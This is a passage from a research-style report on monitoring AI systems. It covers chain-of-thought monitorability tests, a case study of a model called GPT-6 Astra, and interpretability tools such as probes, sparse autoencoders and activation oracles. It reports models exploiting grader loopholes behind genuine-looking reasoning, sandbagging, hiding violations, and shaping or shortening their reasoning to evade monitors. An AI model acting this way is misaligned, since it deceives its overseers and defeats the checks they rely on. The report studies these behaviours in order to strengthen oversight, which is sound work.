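- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer.
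- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematical problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests use a property of the output that researchers can measure reliably, such as whether code cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict it.

Intervention tests need careful scoring, because a model that gives the hinted answer might have given it anyway. Let p₀ be the share of runs with that answer when there is no hint, and p₁ the share when there is one. The smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint must have caused is:

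R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Suppose a model gives the answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 18 of 30 with it. Then R is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or two-thirds, so the hint caused at least 12 of the 18 answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) takes the share of the 18 answers that a monitor attributes to the hint, divides it by R, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that attributes 9 of the 18 to the hint scores 0.5 divided by two-thirds, or 0.75.

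Chance can distort such scores. If a hint has no effect, random variation will still make it seem to have a positive effect about half the time, and the monitor then loses marks for missing an influence that never existed. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe a correction that uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40% to calculate the score. In their original study, one model's monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly) had seemed to fall late in training. The correction showed that the fall was mostly noise, because the model rarely sandbagged by then.

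### Longer reasoning and weaker monitors

In almost every setting OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but results varied with the property being monitored. Monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

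Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. In two of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early in training and then changed little. The researchers cautioned that they had studied only two runs and that much longer training might have a different effect.

The study also tested whether extra computation could make up for a monitor's lack of ability. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors of GPT-5 Thinking, but monitors that could reason also improved when they reasoned for longer. In a separate comparison where the monitored model was o4-mini, longer reasoning helped monitors that could read the model's reasoning more than those that saw only its actions. A weaker monitor can therefore make up some of its shortfall by reasoning for longer, especially if it can read the monitored model's reasoning, but how much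 it can make up remains unclear.

Questioning a model after it has answered can also give a monitor more material. OpenAI tried follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" and gave the monitor the model's reasoning before each reply. This helped most when the original reasoning was brief. Giving the monitor only the replies helped less, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

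#### The monitorability tax

Larger models do more computation for each token they write, so they can do more of their thinking in activations. To measure the effect, OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training differed in scale by up to about a hundredfold, then compared their monitorability at equal levels of capability.

A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This takes extra computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. A company willing to use more computation could instead let the larger model reason for longer. Choosing the smaller model would then mean giving up a little capability for much better monitorability.

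The tax is a practical way to postpone the conflict, since the company keeps most of the capability and gets reasoning that a weaker monitor can use. But OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model departed noticeably from the trend. The researchers measured capability on mathematics, science and coding, the subjects they used in training, so the smaller models might lose more on unfamiliar work. They also did not count the time users would wait for the longer reasoning.

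### Rewarding informative reasoning

Another option is to train a model to keep its reasoning informative. Anwar and colleagues tested this on models with 7 billion weights, in three settings with deliberate loopholes. In the first, programs had to pass only two tests, which the model could see. In the second, a mathematics grader accepted any negative number as correct. In the third, models translated mathematical statements into Lean, a formal language, and any translation that compiled counted as correct, even if it was unrelated to the original statement.

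In the mathematics and Lean settings, models learned to write reasoning that looked genuine and then give an answer that exploited the loophole. This happened even when training rewarded only the task score. Adding a reward for satisfying a monitor made the monitor less accurate in all three settings.

Anwar and colleagues then added a reward for reasoning that makes the output predictable. For each prompt x, the model makes 16 attempts. For an attempt with reasoning z and output o, the training program estimates:

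Î = log π(o | z, x) − log (average of π(o | z′, x) over all 16 chains of thought z′)

Here π is the model's probability of producing the output. Suppose it is 0.8 after the attempt's own reasoning and 0.05 after each of the other fifteen chains of thought. The average is about 0.097, so Î is log(0.8/0.097), or about 2.1 nats. If the probability is 0.8 after all sixteen, Î is zero, because the output was equally likely whichever reasoning the model had written. Nobody needs to label which outputs are cheats to calculate Î.

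With this reward, cheating disappeared during training in the coding setting, never became established in mathematics, and fell but did not stop in Lean. Monitors stayed accurate in coding and mathematics but were somewhat less consistently accurate in Lean. The table shows coverage at the end of training, scored on Emmons and colleagues' scale of 0 to 4.

| What the training rewarded | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
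|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task score and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus informative reasoning | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility was above 3.9 in every case, so it did not reveal that monitors were being misled. In mathematics, rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor raised coverage from 2.13 to 3.27 but made the monitor less accurate. Reasoning can therefore score well on coverage and still mislead a monitor.

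A model could try to earn the new reward by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on science questions and in some runs told it about the reward. In one version, the share of its reasoning that contained the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%. The estimate Î rose by about a quarter, from 0.051 to 0.064, which they don't consider a meaningful difference.

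The method may also reduce accuracy. When the reward was not mentioned, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% for a model trained only on the task score. That gap almost vanished in the versions that described the reward, so the effect may not be stable. A more basic limitation is that the method rewards any information about the output, whether or not it concerns the property someone wants to monitor.

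### GPT-6 Astra in ordinary tests

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Earlier that year, Guan and colleagues had said that OpenAI would publish monitorability results for its new reasoning models as long as chain-of-thought monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes the model's safety testing, reports that its chain-of-thought monitorability is substantially lower than that of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

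Most of the ordinary tests come from the suite in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They use GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor and apply the correction for chance effects. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning, as did monitors that saw both reasoning and actions. Monitors that saw only actions and final outputs did better on Astra.

Monitorability fell mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length. A company could therefore recover much of the lost monitorability by making Astra reason for longer, which is another form of the monitorability tax.

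More reasoning did not close the gap on two tests, one of destructive actions and one of health questions that included a patient's opinion. On both, the added information changed how often Astra gave a particular answer, but the rationale in its reasoning seemed independent of that information. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's short pieces of reasoning often described a workaround as normal code organisation, while Sol's reasoning was more explicit about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

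Astra's better results from actions alone reflect a real improvement on two tests, where its final answers more often acknowledged the hint it had used. On another test, it scored higher because it was worse than Sol at hiding a violation.

#### What Astra can do without writing

Astra may write less because it needs to write less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without any written reasoning. It rated difficulty by how long a problem takes people, and reported the length at which the model solves half the problems. According to the system card, the result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. If the figure is roughly right, Astra doesn't need written reasoning for many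 tasks that earlier models could do only with it.

AISI could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. Outside monitors may have less to read, because OpenAI gives users only a summary of the reasoning. In AISI's longest simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

#### Control over the written reasoning

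Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own chain of thought. It is undesirable for monitoring because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to shape it to mislead. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one example, the models were told to think about anything except a trivia question. Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, while the two older models wrote about the question anyway.

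A controllable model isn't always hard to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability and monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the types of instruction and monitoring test. But there is some direct evidence of a problem with Astra. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning led it to write much less, although a monitor that also saw its actions still caught every violation.

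When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes succeeded on tasks that need little written reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it could disguise reasoning it needed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to such tasks. This does not follow if a harmful task requires only reasoning that looks harmless. Like the agent that writes about its algorithm but not its cheat, a model could write down the calculations it needs and leave out their purpose.

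Lower monitorability also weakens other evidence about a model. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The company takes this as evidence that Astra behaves better. But if every flag was correct and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's misconduct and only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have misbehaved equally often, about 81 times each. Such a large difference in detection rates seems unlikely, since the monitor had access to the models' actions, but a smaller one would still exaggerate Astra's improvement.

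### Recurrent depth

Shortly before the release, the technology news site The Information reported that Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth. A network with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before it produces the next token. If a network with 100 layers runs 50 of them four times each and the rest once, it performs 250 steps per token instead of 100. The extra steps happen in activations, so they don't appear in the chain of thought that a monitor reads. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2025 that models which reason this way might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

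Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said publicly that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out extensive looping, but Astra could still loop a little or have more layers than GPT-4. Other OpenAI researchers denied that Astra reasons in activations instead of words.

OpenAI also says in the system card that it is confident that changes in architecture didn't cause the rise in controllability and that training put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. It notes instead that controllability has risen along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Tomek Korbak, first author of the 2025 paper and now at OpenAI, attributes the fall in monitorability to a jump in the model's intelligence.

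Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, acknowledged that Astra's recurrence seemed limited, but feared that developers would increase it until models reasoned almost entirely in activations. His investigation had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, and he thought that hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined it.

Other critics doubted that greater intelligence could explain the whole decline. They pointed out that Astra's ability to work without written reasoning had risen well above the earlier trend. Its controllability had also increased during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI confirms had not happened with previous models. The critics suggested other possible causes, including training data that describes how companies monitor AI and unnoticed, indirect pressure on the reasoning.

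The first concern is mostly about future models. Doubling a network's depth adds far less sequential computation than writing does, since 1,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 1,000 passes through the network, each building on the last. A model within Pachocki's limit should still need written reasoning for long problems. The second concern is harder to resolve, because outsiders can't inspect the architecture or repeat the training with one change at a time.

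OpenAI's explanation, that monitorability falls because models become more capable, is in some ways more worrying for monitoring than recurrent depth, which a company can decide not to use. If OpenAI is right, other developers should expect the same decline. In the argument's terms, d would shrink as a(S) grows, and readable reasoning would help least with the most capable systems.

OpenAI says it will not accept further losses beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not said what the limit is. The company is trying to reverse the rise in controllability and is studying alternatives to reading the chain of thought, including monitors that read activations.

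## Simple detectors and simplified models for reading internals

Activations are available even when a model writes nothing down. A monitor that reads them can also be very simple, because the monitored system has already processed the text. If a coding agent's activations contain the information that its repair is fake, the monitor only has to find that information, not analyse the code again. Christiano argued that an overseer needs to share the system's knowledge, and reading activations might let even a weak monitor do so. In the argument's terms, d would be large and the monitor could still be understandable.

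### The arithmetic of a linear probe

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the activation, the w's are the learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) and b is −0.2. The total is:

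0.8 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) + (−1.2) × 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5

The score is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, so the probe raises an alarm if its threshold is 0.5. The first number contributed most to the score, but a real activation has thousands of numbers, and most of them have no recognisable meaning on their own.

A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. Training picks the direction that best separates two sets of labelled examples, so differences between the sets other than the labelled one can also affect the direction.

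*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports such an effect in a probe for conversations that could lead to serious harm. The probe rated a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the rating changed to low-stakes, which nobody could have predicted by reading the weights.

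Another uncertainty is that the probe may have learned to predict what GPT-4o would call high-stakes, because GPT-4o labelled the examples. This resembles the diamond-in-the-vault problem, where a reporter could learn to give the answer a person would give instead of the true one.

### Probes against language-model monitors

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six quite different datasets, including medical records. The probes read activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights. The best probes, which also learned how much each token should count, had an average AUC above 0.91. They performed about as well as a separate monitoring model with 8 to 12 billion weights and used roughly a millionth of the compute, because Llama had already computed the activations.

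At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. The strongest monitor overall was Llama-3.3-70B itself, prompted to classify the conversation. The probe on Llama's internals therefore recovered only part of what Llama could detect when prompted. The probe outperformed Llama after extra training on labelled examples from the test settings, and as few as 32 examples helped noticeably. The researchers didn't give the language models the same extra training.

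Google DeepMind has tried probes on a harder problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts can closely resemble legitimate security questions. In the table, overall error is a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much as missed attacks.

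| Monitor | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13% | 21% |
| Improved probe | 2.64% | 3% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55% | 27% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 99% | 63% |

The improved probe performs nearly as well as Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper's figures put Flash and Pro ahead of every probe, although one passage says a variant of the improved probe beats every language model. The error bars are too wide to rank the leading monitors with certainty.

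The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. Suppose a prompt contains 900,000 tokens of harmless code, each scoring −1, and a 100-token request for an attack, with each token scoring +10. The average is still almost exactly −1. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens would give +10.

The improved probe also uses a window of this kind, but it passes the activations through a small neural network and learns which tokens to emphasise. Its score is no longer a simple weighted sum, so some of the gain in reliability came from making the probe less transparent. A simpler fix kept the linear probe and took the peak of a running average. It missed under 2% of attacks in long prompts but raised false alarms on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

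A probe can also sort cases for a more expensive monitor. In Google's tests, the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together they had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though again with wide error bars. McKenzie and colleagues found similar benefits with all but their strongest language model. These benefits imply that probes and language models sometimes make different mistakes.

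Google now uses probes of this kind in public versions of Gemini. According to Kramár and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic have also found that they can detect misuse with little computation. But these probes are built to detect harmful requests from users, for which experts can write plenty of examples. Even so, when Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised attacks as parts of a story, the improved probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as Flash missed.

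Good examples of a model hiding its own misconduct are much harder to collect, and a detector that works on artificial ones may fail on real ones, as Wen and colleagues found.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe's evidence is only a number. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to turn activations into evidence that people can read. Models seem to represent many more concepts than an activation has numbers, by spreading each concept over many numbers that also help to represent others. Researchers call this superposition. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

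x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ

Here fᵢ is the strength of a feature, which can't be negative, and vᵢ is its direction. A common way to train an SAE is to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises the use of many features. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild it from three units of the first direction and four of the second, or from five units of the third alone. Training favours using the third direction alone because the total strength is 5 instead of 7.

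Researchers then collect the passages on which each feature is most active, and a person or a language model labels the feature. If a feature is most active on passages about faking results, a monitor could raise an alarm whenever that feature is active and show a person those passages. Natural language autoencoders have a similar aim but describe an activation in sentences.

In this example, both combinations rebuild (3, 4) perfectly, so an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the concepts the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs they tried found only 7–9% of the true features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

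On activations from real models, the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions in which either the directions or the pattern of active features was fixed at random. The random versions scored about as well as the trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts from a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). A convincing label is therefore weak evidence that a feature does what the label suggests in the model's computation.

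SAEs have also done poorly in practical tests. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, and the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that adding SAEs to a collection of ordinary probes did not consistently improve performance.

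These comparisons do less to weaken the case for using SAEs to look for the unexpected. To train a probe, someone has to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so it could in principle reveal a kind of misconduct that nobody had thought of. But someone still has to notice the relevant feature among what may be millions, and its label has to be right.

### Tracing a path from input to output

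A list of features shows what a model may be representing at one stage of its computation, but not how the model uses that information. Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, link features into a path from the input to the output.

To make one, researchers train a stand-in for part of the network, called a cross-layer transcoder. It converts the activations entering a layer into features, much as an SAE does, but uses them to predict what that layer and later ones will compute. For a particular prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature contributes to each later one:

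contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of its connection to the later feature

A feature of strength 2 with a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1. The program drops the weakest links and draws the rest as a graph. In Anthropic's best-known example, a Claude model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. One path in the graph runs from Dallas to features for Texas and then to Austin. The model never wrote "Texas", so a monitor that read only its output would have missed this step.

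Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) point out in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the graphs don't fully explain why a model's attention goes to one token and not another. The general connections between features are also so noisy that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt. A clear graph for one prompt may therefore reveal little about how the model will handle another.

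The stand-in may also reach the right output through different steps from the original model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of direct links that produced the same behaviour. In the Dallas example, a graph with this error would connect Dallas directly to Austin and leave out Texas. A monitor looking for a hidden plan needs these intermediate steps. The result shows that the error can happen, but not how common it is in large language models.

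Researchers could avoid using a simplified stand-in model by tracing individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do, which goes against the usual reason for using SAEs. People would still have to work out what each neuron represents.

### Language models built to be understood

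Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself simpler. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has so few connections that a person can trace them.

To measure the benefit, the researchers used 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as much of the model as it could without letting performance fall below a set level. The remaining circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those from ordinary, or dense, models that were equally good at predicting code. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies whether it is single or double, and the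 attention mechanism copies that information to the end of the text.

A more complicated circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and treats the list as nested inside another if the average exceeds a cutoff. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the cutoff is 0.15. Among ten tokens, one open bracket averages 0.1 and two average 0.2, so the method works. But two open brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the model can be expected to close a long nested list with one bracket too few.

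Gao and colleagues tested this prediction and found that the model did make the mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The researchers also fooled the model by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Understanding the mechanism led them to errors that ordinary testing might have missed, and finding such errors is one of the main reasons to want an understandable monitor.

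#### The price in capability

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more zero weights had smaller circuits but were worse at predicting code. Larger models with the same number of nonzero weights improved this trade-off, as they were more capable and had smaller circuits.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. Even the three simple circuits they studied closely took about a day's work each. Replying to Gao's post announcing the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

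Companies might not have to make their main models sparse. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between the sparse model's activations and those of a dense model. When they changed the signal for the type of quotation mark in a sparse model and used a bridge to apply the change to a four-layer dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the wrong mark. They suggest training a sparse model in this way on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. A company could also use a sparse model only as the monitor, since the monitor may need less ability than the agent. But current sparse models are probably much too weak to recognise subtle cheating in code.

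#### How much of a sparse model people can explain

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have short explanations. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model wrote short programs to describe those places, for example as "words inside quotation marks". A description passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect and the places it excluded accounted for no more than 25%.

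Suppose removing a weight raises the model's prediction error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the description applies reduces the increase to 0.002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else reduces the increase only to 0.009, those places account for 10%, so the description passes.

On text that the language model had not seen, about 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had short descriptions that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training clearly helps, but most nonzero weights still had no short description that worked. Even a description that passes explains only when a weight matters, not what it does.

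A readable circuit can also misrepresent the model. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then applied the same kind of pruning to a deliberately absurd task, continuing sentences about men with "is" and sentences about women with "when". Pruning still produced a circuit of about 30 parts that was more than 95% accurate, although the model had no reason to learn the task.

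In another test, the model completed sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the pronoun that matched the first person's gender or the one opposite to the second's. Many of the circuits used the second rule and failed when both people had the same gender. The original model was right in 81% of those cases, so it can't have relied on that rule. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. He set the removed parts to zero, but thinks that setting them to their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, may give more faithful circuits.

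### Interpretability as one safeguard among several

A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could easily say what people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and co-authored its work on Gemini probes, once accepted this argument. In 2025 he changed his mind and wrote that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough.

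Nanda argued that the tools miss things, that researchers have no independent record of a model's computation to check the tools' results against, and that models contain a long tail of messy special cases. An advanced model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools can't read it. Most persuasively, he argued that finding evidence of deception is much easier than showing there is none. Even if people understood 99% of a model, the deceptive part could be in the other 1%.

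One commenter replied that people could then run only the 99% they understood. Another agreed in principle but objected that no existing explanation accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. Nanda added that many individually sensible pieces could still produce surprises when combined.

A stronger reply was that interpretability may be necessary even if it is unreliable. If a safe model and a dangerous one behave identically in every test people can run, people could tell them apart only by their internals. This is the same problem as with the vault. The argument is a good reason to keep working on these tools, but it doesn't make the current ones more accurate.

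Nanda still recommended interpretability as part of several imperfect layers of defence. Probes that need little compute would trigger monitors that need more, and researchers would use SAEs or similar tools to investigate strange behaviour. He thought monitoring the chain of thought was probably a more promising place to start. A researcher who works on controlling untrustworthy AI agreed with most of this but expected the most dangerous models to reason in ways that people can't read. He also doubted that evidence from internals would convince others that a model was deceptive. The decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra lends some support to his concern about unreadable reasoning.

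Nanda's case for layers is convincing as long as the layers make different mistakes. Google's results suggest that probes and language models differ enough that combining them helps detect harmful requests. Researchers don't know whether combining them also helps detect misconduct that a model hides, because they have too few realistic examples to measure how often both monitors would miss the same ones.

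## Language models that describe another model's internals

A probe reduces an activation to one number, and a sparse autoencoder produces features that someone still has to label. A language model could instead read the activations and describe them in ordinary words. Nobody would understand how this explainer model arrives at its descriptions, but under the reliance premise, understandable evidence can substitute for that understanding. The explainer could then be as capable as the system it examines, and people would only have to read its reports.

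### Labels for single neurons

In an early example from 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label individual neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 read passages that most activated a neuron and wrote a short label for what the passages had in common. The researchers scored the label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on further text. For example, the label "cooking" scores well if the neuron is active on "simmer" and "oven" but not on "bicycle".

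*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), a critique of a later method, repeats a warning that OpenAI's researchers had themselves given. A label can predict a neuron's activity only because it describes something that often accompanies what the neuron responds to. For example, if a neuron responds to instructions, the label "cooking" will predict its activity on a collection of recipes but not on a furniture manual.

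### Asking questions about activations

Later explainers read whole activations. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made oracles for four models, using a copy of each model to read that model's activations. The question to the oracle contains placeholders, and at each placeholder a program adds an activation from the monitored model to the oracle's own:

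h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the monitored model's activation, and ‖h‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the program shrinks v to length 10 before adding it, so that v doesn't overwhelm the oracle's computation.

The oracles learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an assistant's instructions, such as what tone it was adopting
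- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive
- requests to predict the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on 20 models that play a version of the game Taboo. Each model had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold" or "moon", without using it. The researchers ran each model on a prompt that didn't contain its word, so the oracle couldn't find the word by merely reconstructing the prompt. They gave the model's activations to the oracle and asked what the word was. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

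On a second test, in which a model secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle's lead was smaller, at 59% to 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle did worse than a method that did not use the model's internals. That method had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

#### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An oracle that is right one time in five would still be useful if people could tell which answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared five ways to measure confidence on four oracles, with 6,000 Taboo questions for each combination. The table shows three of the five measures. The AUC measures how well each confidence score separates right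 answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
| Agreement among twenty answers to the same question | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| The oracle's probabilities for a list of 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The written numbers were useless because one oracle wrote "100" almost every time and another gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. The candidate list improved both the answers and the confidence scores, partly because it stopped the oracle from answering with generic words such as "secret" or "password". With the list, at least 90% of the answers in the more confident half were correct.

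An auditor looking for an unknown motive has no list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers on safety questions were too generic to check. Better training has helped only a little so far. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and gave the oracle more layers to read. They describe the capability gains as marginal.

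#### An oracle that learned to leave something out

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles did worse when they were trained on activations from the model under suspicion. They made Taboo models with five different secret words and trained an oracle on each. When the models being read gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word.

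The information had reached these oracles, since a linear probe on an oracle's activations could still identify the secret word far more often than chance. When the researchers removed the effects of the additional training from a band of middle layers, the oracle gave the right word a higher probability again. Bersia and Gaintseva didn't establish why the blind spot forms. The oracle may learn to ignore the word because a word present behind every training example never helps distinguish one answer from another.

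The study covers one small model and five words, but it shows that an explainer can develop a blind spot for exactly what an auditor wants to find. It also reports that these oracles often gave wrong answers confidently.

### Turning activations into text and back

An activation oracle needs training questions with known answers, and a question can suggest its own answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a four-step method, developed at Anthropic, that is meant to avoid both problems.

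1. The monitored model processes some text, and a program records one activation, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
2. A copy of the model, called the verbalizer, receives the activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages to describe it.
3. A second copy, called the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the chosen one, reads the description and estimates the original activation.
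4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the estimate and the original.

The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / variance of the activations)

The variance is the error from always guessing the average activation. If the variance is 1.0 and the error is 0.3, the score is 1 − 0.3/1.0 = 0.7. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variance. The score doesn't show whether the missing part matters for safety.

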